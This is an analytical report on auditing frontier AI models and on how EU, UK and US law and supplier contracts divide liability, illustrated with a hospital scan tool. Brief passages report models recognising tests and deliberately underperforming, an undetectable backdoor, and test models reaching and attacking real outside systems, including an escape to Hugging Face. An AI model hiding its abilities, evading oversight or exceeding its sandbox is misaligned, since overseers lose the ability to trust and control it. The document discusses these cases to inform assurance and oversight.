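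In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend roughly this process for the developers of the most capable models. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that develops standards for AI audits, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that carry out assessments, so they have a stake in the idea. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) adds that an assessment should cover how people built and run a system as well as its results, and recommend specific improvements.

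If a model gives dangerous help on 1 in 100 attempts, the chance that 300 attempts all produce harmless answers is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An assessor who gets 300 harmless answers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but only for attempts like those. A more skilled or persistent user might succeed far more often.

Assessors rarely get as much time as they want. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the non-profit SecureBio agreed with OpenAI to spend five business days testing the biological abilities of OpenAI's Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule but got only four days. The standard it follows, AEF-1, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

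### What more access lets an assessor find

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Each level adds access to the one before, and the costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Can find | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
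| 2 | Months; safety documents, some training data, staff interviews, versions without safeguards | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in the parts not sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years; weights, all training data, relevant internal messages | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
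| 4 | Continuous; surprise inspections, hardware checks, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only the first level achievable immediately, and found only a few existing assessments that reached it. They recommended the first level as the minimum for all leading models and the second as the next goal for the most advanced developers. They judged the fourth level infeasible at the time.

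Querying alone is a weak way to judge a model that can recognise a test. An OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR wrote that the company was losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. An assessor with access to a model's internal workings can look for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. An assessor can also test a version without safeguards to see how much harm the model could do if they failed.

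A developer's documents can be as useful to an assessor as the model's weights. Researchers at Michigan measured the weak performance of Epic's sepsis model using only its scores. But an assessor with Epic's development records could have seen, before any hospital bought the model, that the company identified sepsis cases from hospital bills. Even complete access has limits, because Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a backdoor that can go undetected by a checker who has everything except its key.

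Developers hesitate to give outsiders this much access, because a leak of the weights or safety documents could harm them. Assessors similarly worry about sharing their test questions, which lose their value once a developer has seen them. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a technical remedy, confidential auditing, which lets an assessor test a model without the developer sharing the model or the assessor sharing the tests. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this inside protected hardware, though only on small systems not in commercial use. Companies already manage the same problem during mergers by having a small team read the other side's secrets under strict conditions.

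### What companies and governments have promised

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term his administration now uses for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control it asks for:

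- controls on a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or which standards they apply. On 3 December, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment on board committees is weaker, as the companies only "will aim" to have them meet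 by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The US government also tests models itself. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told several agencies to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out using this scheme to require a licence or permit for a new model.

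The administration settled the details by August but did not publish them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even disclose who took part, although OpenAI says it submitted Astra. Critics compare this with testing drugs or cars in secret. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* replies that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the scheme's real use is to give the government early notice of new hacking abilities, which it has reason to keep private. That is a plausible defence of the secrecy, but it also means that customers get no assurance from the scheme, and the hospital learns nothing from it about the scan tool or the base model underneath.

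California has gone further towards regulating the assessors. In September its governor signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked experts to advise by November on whether to place evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems.

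The UK started with the market for assessments rather than the leading developers. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the country's AI assurance market had 524 companies in 2024, though independent assessors made up a relatively small part of it. The department found the quality of their services unclear. None of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

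The department considered certifying individual assessors, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms, but judged all three premature because the standards are still developing and an official certificate could suggest agreement on methods that doesn't exist. It thought certifying individuals was the most promising option in the near term, and planned a consortium to prepare for it by working out what skills and information assessors need. It also planned an £11 million fund for new assessment methods, with a first round due to open in spring 2026. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026. A British hospital hiring an assessor still has no official mark of quality to look for.

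### Who chooses the assessor and who pays

Brundage and colleagues support outside assessment partly by pointing to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, after which critics blamed regulators for letting the company certify too much of its own work. They also cite Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation, as evidence that companies will pay for independent certification if customers avoid products without it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of AI developers, says outsiders bring independent methods and specialist knowledge, especially for models close to dangerous abilities, but can't replace internal teams who know the systems better.

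One problem is that the developer usually picks the outside assessor. Most assessors are funded by philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Many are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes them as vulnerable to becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess. Financial auditing shows the risk, since Enron and Wirecard both collapsed after their auditors had approved their accounts.

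An assessor that takes no money can still depend on a developer for access. METR, a prominent non-profit evaluator, said in one report that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. It doesn't otherwise accept payment from AI companies. NPR reports that Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic chose in September to place evaluators inside Anthropic, already helps promote Anthropic's tools to businesses.

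AEF-1, the standard that SecureBio used, is meant to deal with such conflicts. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founders include METR and AVERI, wrote it as a list of minimum conditions for independent assessments. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's rules are too weak, because they don't cover an assessor who recently worked for the developer or has a job offer from it, and they let the assessor's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He adds that no such rules can stop an assessor from worrying whether the developer will invite it back.

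Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, gives the usual argument against banning all connections between assessors and developers. Anyone expert enough to assess these systems has probably met the people who build them, so a ban would leave few assessors. This is a good reason to tolerate past jobs that the assessor discloses, but a poor one to tolerate a pending job offer, because an assessor can wait until the assessment is finished before considering a job.

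Brundage and colleagues would have assessors disclose their finances, wait before moving between assessment and industry, and work under standard terms so that developers can't shop around for a lenient assessor. At the third level and above, they would bar the assessed company from paying the assessor. Insurers, regulators, an industry levy or large customers could pay instead. Insurers have a particular interest in accurate results because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well any of these arrangements work, and they don't recommend one.

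For the scan tool, a group of hospitals could hire the laboratory together. They would choose the assessor and see its full report, though they would still need the integrator's permission for anything beyond ordinary queries.

### Whether the tests measure the right things

Independent assessments are of little use if the tests are poor. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that each added component makes the results vary more.

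Defenders of the tests reject the label "pseudoscience" but don't claim that the tests prove a model safe. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, considers test results among the best evidence the industry has. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, doubts that they reveal much beyond the settings tested, but thinks they have given strong evidence that current models aren't pursuing long-term goals of their own. The disagreement is mostly about how far a result applies beyond the test. A sepsis model's test score can be correct and still not apply at another hospital, and a language model's score on hacking tasks can likewise be correct and not apply in other settings.

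Even a sound test can mislead if its scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most serious risks and protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do. The group's earlier study, *Assessing AI* (2025), argued that some assessors must be free to choose what they examine and how they describe their findings.

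Brundage and colleagues answer this objection by proposing audits of the whole company. They describe how an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An assessor may examine the best-known model while a riskier version runs elsewhere, or test settings that the company changes the following week. Safe components can also combine into an unsafe product. But even a thorough audit of the developer would cover only the base model and the company's practices, not the integrator's fine-tuning or the hospital's older scanner.

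### A fault at one test supplier

Somebody also has to check the assessors' work. In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that models taking part in cybersecurity tests had reached real systems outside the test. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three such cases in environments that other companies had supplied. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed until somebody told them.

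An opinion column in SC Media traces part of this to Irregular, which runs such tests for AI developers. In one OpenAI test, the model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the environment was connected. The name of an invented target matched a real website, which the model then attacked. Irregular later said that the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed all came from the same fault in one test scenario. It fixed the fault and notified those affected.

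A single mistake by a supplier could affect every developer that hired it, even though those developers may have thought they were getting separate evidence. Such a mistake can also distort scores, since a model with internet access might find help that an isolated one couldn't. A different supplier would be unlikely to repeat the same mistake. Testing in-house doesn't remove the risk, since the intrusion at Hugging Face began when models escaped from OpenAI's own isolated test environment.

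The column suggests that assessors keep a dated record of every run, covering the version of the test environment, its network rules, the permitted targets and the model's settings. If someone finds a fault months later, the assessor can then tell each customer whether its tests were affected. The customer's contract would have to include a right to this information. A laboratory that tests scan tools needs similar records, because an error in its set of confirmed diagnoses would affect every tool it has graded.

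### What the user organisation checks itself

Buyers can start with the supplier's documents. TechTarget's *How the AI Executive Order shifts vendor management strategies* (2026) recommends asking which base model a product uses, who hosts it, and how the supplier tests it and announces updates. It also advises buyers not to treat participation in the federal testing scheme as government approval. These questions are easy to ask, but the answers are still the supplier's claims.

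In 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on models used for decisions such as lending. It told banks to validate the models they buy as well as those they build, using staff who had not developed the model and had no stake in its approval. The supplier was to provide its test results and explain the model's limits. If the supplier kept the code secret, the bank might have to rely more on testing how the output changed with the inputs and on comparing the model with alternatives. Either way, the bank was to compare the model's predictions with what happened to its own customers.

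Medical-device rules put most of the work on the manufacturer. In the US, software that analyses medical images to help with a diagnosis is normally a device, so the integrator that sells the scan tool has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before marketing it. In the EU, an independent "notified body" reviews such software. The manufacturer chooses and pays that body, much as AI developers do with their auditors, but public authorities decide which bodies qualify and can disqualify them.

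| Task | Bank with a supplier's lending model (US guidance of 2011) | Hospital with a scan tool (US device rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Provide evidence that the model works | Supplier | Manufacturer |
| Review the evidence before use | The bank's own validators | FDA |
| Test it on the user's own cases | The bank | The hospital, if it chooses |
| Deal with later changes | The bank monitors and validates again | The manufacturer seeks clearance for significant changes, sometimes in advance |

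The device system spares each hospital from repeating the same review, which suits small hospitals without data scientists. But the evidence comes from patients and scanners that the manufacturer chose. Under the banking system, the first hospital to validate the model would have found a problem like Epic's, but each organisation has to repeat the work, and many don't have the staff for it. Hospitals need some local testing under either system, because the alert threshold that suited Epic's second model at one site would have missed many cases at another.

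The hospital can run a small test of its own. Suppose it runs the scan tool without showing the drafts to radiologists until it has collected 200 nodules that its specialists have confirmed. If the tool found 180 of them, its true detection rate for patients like these is probably between 85% and 94%. A test of this size would reveal a tool that misses a third of the nodules on the hospital's older scanner, provided enough of the 200 came from that machine, but it wouldn't reveal a cheaper copy that reads one scan in a hundred worse. The hospital would also have to record which version it tested, and test again when the integrator replaces it.

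## How statutes divide liability between makers and users

Suppose the scan tool misses a nodule, the radiologist trusts the draft report, and two years later the patient has advanced lung cancer. Two EU laws help to decide who pays for the harm, even if the hospital tested the tool and the integrator signed every file. The AI Act sets duties for organisations in the chain, which public authorities enforce. The Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation. A breach of the AI Act doesn't by itself entitle the patient to compensation, but it can help to prove the claim.

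### Provider and deployer

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name (defined alongside the Act's text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*). A deployer uses a system in its professional work.

The integrator sells the scan tool under its own name, so it is the tool's provider. The developer is the provider of the underlying general-purpose model, and the hospital is the deployer. The Act classes the tool as high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must review before sale. The integrator must therefore manage the tool's risks, document it, make sure it keeps logs and take it through the review. The hospital must follow the manual, assign competent staff to oversee the tool, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

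The EU AI Act gives the host no role of its own. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) also omits the host, dividing the chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that real chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles suggest. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output there, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

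A hospital can become a provider without meaning to. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the Act's amended text, lists three ways this can happen. The hospital might put its own name on the tool, perhaps to offer scan reading to smaller clinics, although a contract can leave the duties with the integrator in that case. It might substantially modify the tool, for example by training it further in a way the original review didn't cover. Or it might take a general-purpose chatbot not classed as high-risk and set it up to read scans. Local fine-tuning, like each hospital's work on Epic's second sepsis model, would probably not count as substantial modification if the supplier had planned for it and included it in the review.

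The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new one by handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. It doesn't owe this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid the duty with one sentence in its terms, and a hospital that ignores that sentence takes on a provider's duties with no right to the company's help.

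### What suppliers have to hand over

The integrator needs its suppliers' help to meet its duties. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it, which includes the host. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 25 doesn't mention attestation or spot checks here, but the integrator can ask for them, and the reference to the state of the art will strengthen its case as these methods become common. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover suppliers of general-purpose models.

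Makers of general-purpose models also owe information to everyone who builds on those models, whether or not the result is high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, their documentation must give an integrator a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the contents, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture, instructions for integrating it, and the type, origin and selection of its training data. The maker may protect its trade secrets. An integrator that thinks it has received too little information can complain to the Commission, which published its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) in July.

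This right doesn't extend beyond the integrator, so the hospital gets only the summary of training content that the developer must publish. Developers of open-source models don't have to write documentation for integrators unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

An integrator that fine-tunes a general-purpose model does not usually become the provider of a new one. The Commission sets the threshold at one-third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens of scans and reports takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, almost 50,000 times fewer than the threshold. The integrator is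 still the provider of the high-risk tool because it sells the tool.

Cursor's Composer 2 is above the threshold, because Cursor's own training took roughly three times as much computing power as the Kimi base. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor would be its provider under the Commission's guidelines. Cursor would have to document only its changes and the new training data, but it would struggle to do that without naming the base model. The threshold comes from those guidelines, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

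The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed many of these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or education, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The scan tool is in the second group. Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced* reports that negotiators also agreed a compromise on overlaps with other product laws, including those for medical devices, so device law may supply some of the tool's requirements.

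The rules for general-purpose models were not delayed. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the rules took effect. The integrator can therefore already demand documentation for a recent base model, but most of the Act's requirements for the finished tool are still more than a year and a half away.

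### A claim without proof of carelessness

The patient's claim for compensation comes from the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. Member states have until 9 December that year to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

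A manufacturer is liable under the new rules even if it took every care. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can reasonably expect or that the law requires. The Directive compensates people for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but does not cover losses between businesses.

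Software counts as a product even if the customer only uses it through a cloud service, according to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the European Union Directive. The Directive exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity, but whoever builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

An update can bring an older tool under the new rules. If the integrator substantially modifies version 4.2 in 2027, the result counts as a new product from the day of the change. APIL, the British association of personal injury lawyers, has asked whether an AI update could change a product so much that the original producer escapes liability. Under the Directive, the producer remains liable if it supplied or authorised the update. If somebody else changed the product without the producer's consent, that party becomes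 liable as a manufacturer.

### Whom the patient can sue

The integrator is the obvious defendant because it made the tool and is also liable for defective components that it built in or allowed others to connect.

The patient can also sue the developer if a defect in the base model made the tool defective. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the tool's design or the integrator's instructions. For example, it could argue that it sold a model for describing images and that the integrator chose to use it for diagnosis. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

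The host's liability is less certain. The definition of a component includes a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The scan tool can't work without the host's machines, so a court could treat hosting as a component and the host as its maker. The recitals exclude internet access but don't mention hosting.

A host that secretly serves a cheaper model may itself become a manufacturer, because it has altered the product without the integrator's consent. The integrator would argue that the defect arose later and outside its control. A court might reject that argument, since a product remains under its maker's control as long as the maker can update it. A third party's misconduct also doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the patient.

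The hospital normally falls outside the Directive because it uses the tool and doesn't make or sell it. It would become a manufacturer if it built a tool for its own use. Otherwise the patient has to sue the hospital under national law, usually by proving that it was careless. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier through court-ordered disclosure and a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

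| Where the fault lies | Whom the patient can sue | Who holds the main evidence | Who can recover from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Integrator and developer | Developer (training and test records) | Integrator from developer |
| Fine-tuning | Integrator | Integrator | Nobody from the developer, if its component was sound |
| Hosting error | Integrator, probably host | Host (logs) | Integrator from host |
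| Secret substitution by the host | Host, probably integrator | Host (logs, which it may have falsified) | Integrator from host |
| Careless use of a sound tool | Hospital, under national law | Hospital | Depends on national law and contracts |

When several organisations are liable for the same harm, the patient can collect the whole sum from any of them, and no contract can limit what the patient receives. If the damages are 300,000 euros and a court finds both the integrator and the developer liable, the patient can collect all of it from the integrator, which must then recover the developer's share under national law. If the developer is bankrupt, the integrator bears the loss.

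Contracts can change who finally pays. An integrator may agree not to recover anything from a small software supplier, meaning one with fewer than 50 staff and at most 10 million euros in yearly turnover or assets. A start-up with a promising base model might insist on this, and the integrator would then in effect insure the start-up.

Because the integrator is likely to pay first, it has a reason to check its suppliers. Spot-checking the host for 5,000 euros a year pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of a 300,000-euro claim by more than about 1.7 percentage points.

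### Who must produce the evidence

The patient has no access to the weights, the training data or the logs. Once the patient presents a plausible case, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court has to keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who attends a hearing. The court can also make the defendant compile its records and present them in a form people can understand.

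A patient who sues only the integrator may not get the host's logs, because the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The logs may also be gone, since the AI Act's minimum retention period is six months and a missed cancer can take years to show. The patient has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation lapses ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. An integrator that wants to defend itself should therefore keep its records, including the signed ones, much longer than the Act requires.

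Courts must presume that the tool was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence, if the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Under the recitals, a product without legally required logging functions counts as breaking such a rule. The AI Act's logging requirement won't apply to the scan tool before August 2028, so until then the patient would have to find a breach of medical-device law instead.

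If technical complexity still makes the case too hard to prove, the patient need only show that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused the harm. The recitals give AI as an example, and the patient doesn't have to explain how the system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The undetectable backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed might qualify. The integrator could plausibly use this defence, but a developer that planted the backdoor could hardly do so, because it holds the key. Member states may withhold the defence in some circumstances, so the outcome could vary by country.

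Even with these presumptions, a patient can prove little from one missed nodule. A tool that finds 90% of nodules misses 10 in every 100 when it works as promised, and the court would have to decide whether the public can expect better. Suppose the patient proves that the host had swapped in a copy that finds 89% and so misses 11 in 100. If those 11 include the 10 that the genuine tool would have missed, the swap caused only one of them, so the chance that it caused this patient's miss is about 9%.

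A patient whose hospital used the older scanner has a stronger case. If the tool misses a third of the nodules on that scanner's images, about 23 of every 33 misses are extra, so there is about a 70% chance that the scanner problem caused the patient's miss. That might be enough under the lighter test.

Testing the stored scan can be more informative than these averages. An expert can run the genuine version 4.2 on it several times, and if the model marks the nodule every time, the swap almost certainly caused the miss. This test requires somebody to have kept the scan, the weights of version 4.2 and evidence of what the host ran that day.

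### Britain, California and Congress

The new Directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, but Northern Ireland has to implement it (Mondaq, *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*). A patient in Belfast will therefore have rights that a patient in Liverpool lacks. In November a committee of MPs listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

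The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, published proposals on 8 October 2026 to extend the Consumer Protection Act 1987 to software and AI systems (*Product liability*). According to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026), the Commission is also consulting on whether AI models should count as products, which could determine whether a patient can sue the developer of the base model.

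Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) compares the British proposals with the EU's rules. The proposals would leave out connected digital services because the claimant can sue the producer directly, so a host that merely made an error might escape a patient's claim. They also contain no presumption that a defect caused the harm, although the Commission invites views on adding one.

Where a defect is exceptionally hard to prove, the Law Commission proposes giving the defendant a choice that the EU doesn't offer. The defendant can accept the alleged defect and pay damages that start at 50%, or contest it and take on the burden of disproving it. If the patient's damages were £200,000, the integrator could accept the defect and pay about £100,000. Leaving legal costs aside, accepting is cheaper if the integrator thinks its chance of losing is more than half.

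A rival's better tool could also matter more in Britain than in the EU. One proposed British test is whether a product posed a materially greater risk than others available at the time with comparable benefits, whereas under the EU Directive a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the final report is due late that year, so Parliament is unlikely to change the law before 2028.

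California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the integrator nor the hospital could use that defence in a Californian court. They could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was at fault. The law does not decide how the developer, integrator, host and hospital share the loss, and the patient still needs a claim under existing law.

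A discussion draft in Congress called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That description fits the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems better than it fits a tool that misses a nodule on a scan. The draft would leave stronger state laws in place, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

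### Whether the developer or the hospital should pay

The case for holding the developer liable starts with its control over the model. The developer chose the training data and knows the model's weaknesses, and one correction to a base model can improve every product built on it. Only the developer can rule out some hidden flaws. The Law Commission's reasons for strict liability, quoted by Marks & Clerk, also apply. Manufacturers can usually absorb losses better than consumers, through insurance or higher prices, and injured people struggle to prove what went wrong.

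Developers can argue that they can't foresee or test every use of a general-purpose model. A developer liable for every medical error might forbid medical uses, or charge people who only draft emails for the risks that hospitals take. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, partly supports this argument. Bristows' *Can AI be sued* reports the taskforce's view that model developers are unlikely to owe a duty over unforeseeable uses that nobody further down the chain had tested sufficiently. The argument is much weaker for the integrator, which chose the medical use and can test the model for it.

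The argument for holding the hospital liable is that it decides whether to use the tool, on which scanner, and how much its radiologists rely on the drafts. Only the hospital is in a position to notice that its older scanner produces thicker slices. If the makers always paid the damages, the hospital would have less reason to test the tool on its own scans.

But the hospital can't see the weights or the host's logs, and its own tests are too small to reveal a slightly worse copy of the model. It might also be negligent under English law if it avoided the tool. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* reports the taskforce's view that professionals may sometimes be negligent for failing to use AI. If a small hospital were liable for hidden faults, it would carry a risk it could neither measure nor reduce.

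It is fairer for the hospital to pay for careless use and the makers to pay for faults the hospital could not have found. The EU's rules come close to this. But since the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, patients have more help in suing the integrator than in suing the hospital, even when the hospital's staff made the mistake. Lawyers will therefore tend to look for a defect in the tool first.

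## How contracts, insurers and courts divide the remaining losses

The EU's product liability rules compensate injured people but do not cover losses between businesses. If the integrator installs a faulty update to the scan tool and the hospital has to call back thousands of patients and reread their scans, the hospital's contract with the integrator largely decides who pays.

### Clauses that move risk

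| Clause | What it does | What the hospital could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Promises a fact about the product, so the customer can claim if it is false | Version 4.2, with unrounded weights, reads every scan |
| Liability cap | Limits what one side can owe the other | Five years' fees, and no limit for deliberate substitution |
| Indemnity | Makes one side pay claims that outsiders bring against the other | The integrator covers patients' claims over a faulty version |
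| Notice of changes | Gives the customer time to test or leave | 90 days, with both versions running meanwhile |
| Audit right | Lets the customer or its assessor inspect | Attestation reports, and reruns of scans the hospital picks |
| Log retention | Fixes who keeps which records, and for how long | The version behind each draft, for as long as patients can sue |

*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) recommends most of these clauses, but warns that a contract can't change who counts as provider or deployer under the Act. National Law Review's *Pre-Contract Due Diligence and Operational Safeguards for AI Vendor Engagements* (2026) suggests making the supplier responsible for everything its subcontractors do. That clause would let the hospital claim from the integrator for the host's mistakes, even if the hospital has no contract with the host.

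A warranty that the host runs version 4.2 is worth little if the hospital can't show that the host broke it. The parties can agree in advance what counts as proof. They could list the configurations the host may use, name the test and the number of failures that amount to a breach, and count a missing record against whoever should have kept it. Otherwise the hospital would have to persuade a judge that a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate proves a breach.

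Customers and vendors argue mostly about who should answer for wrong output. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) describes customers arguing that the vendor chose the model and is best placed to test it, and vendors replying that the output varies by chance and depends on what the customer feeds in. The vendor's argument is a fair reason not to promise that the scan tool will be 90% accurate on an old scanner the vendor has never seen, but it doesn't justify refusing a warranty about which weights are running, because the hospital's scans don't affect that.

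### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

An integrator that builds on a commercial API usually accepts the provider's standard terms. Anthropic's clearest promise about model identity is in its documentation, where *Model IDs and versioning* states that each model ID refers to one fixed version whose weights and configuration Anthropic doesn't update. The request router, the safety classifiers and the software that picks tokens can still change, and Anthropic warns that this occasionally alters a model's behaviour slightly. The classifiers that diverted some Claude Fable 5 requests are among these changeable parts, so the promise doesn't guarantee that every request reaches the weights its model ID refers to.

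Anthropic also gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*. On 23 November 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January, 60 days later. A hospital that wanted to repeat a 200-nodule test on the replacement in that time would have to confirm more than three nodules a day. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude on Bedrock, as Google does for the version it manages.

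Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic provides the service "as is" and doesn't warrant that it matches the documentation. A customer who discovered that the weights behind a model ID had changed, contrary to the documentation, might therefore struggle to claim compensation.

OpenAI warrants in the May 2025 version of its services agreement that the services will match their documentation "in all material respects", so the warranty covers only what the documentation specifies. OpenAI has to notify customers of an update only if it materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. A switch to rounded weights that lowered a test score by half a point would probably not require notice.

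Both companies generally limit their liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Their indemnities cover claims that the service infringes somebody's intellectual property, but not claims that an answer injured somebody. OpenAI's customers indemnify OpenAI against claims related to their own applications, and the liability cap doesn't apply to indemnities. If a patient sued OpenAI over a scan tool that an integrator built on its API, the integrator could owe OpenAI the whole sum, while OpenAI would normally owe the integrator no more than a year's fees for a faulty model.

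OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and forbid customers to analyse medical images with ChatGPT for Healthcare. A hospital that did so would have a weak claim under the contract. Customers are also responsible for whatever OpenAI's agents do on their behalf.

The terms don't give a customer much evidence either. Once a year, OpenAI will supply an independent auditor's report on its security controls, but the report doesn't show which model answered a request. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, the results of audits and inspections are OpenAI's confidential information, so a hospital that learned something worrying couldn't freely warn other hospitals. OpenAI normally deletes the customer's content within 30 days of an agreement ending, so a hospital that might face a lawsuit years later has to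 keep its own copy.

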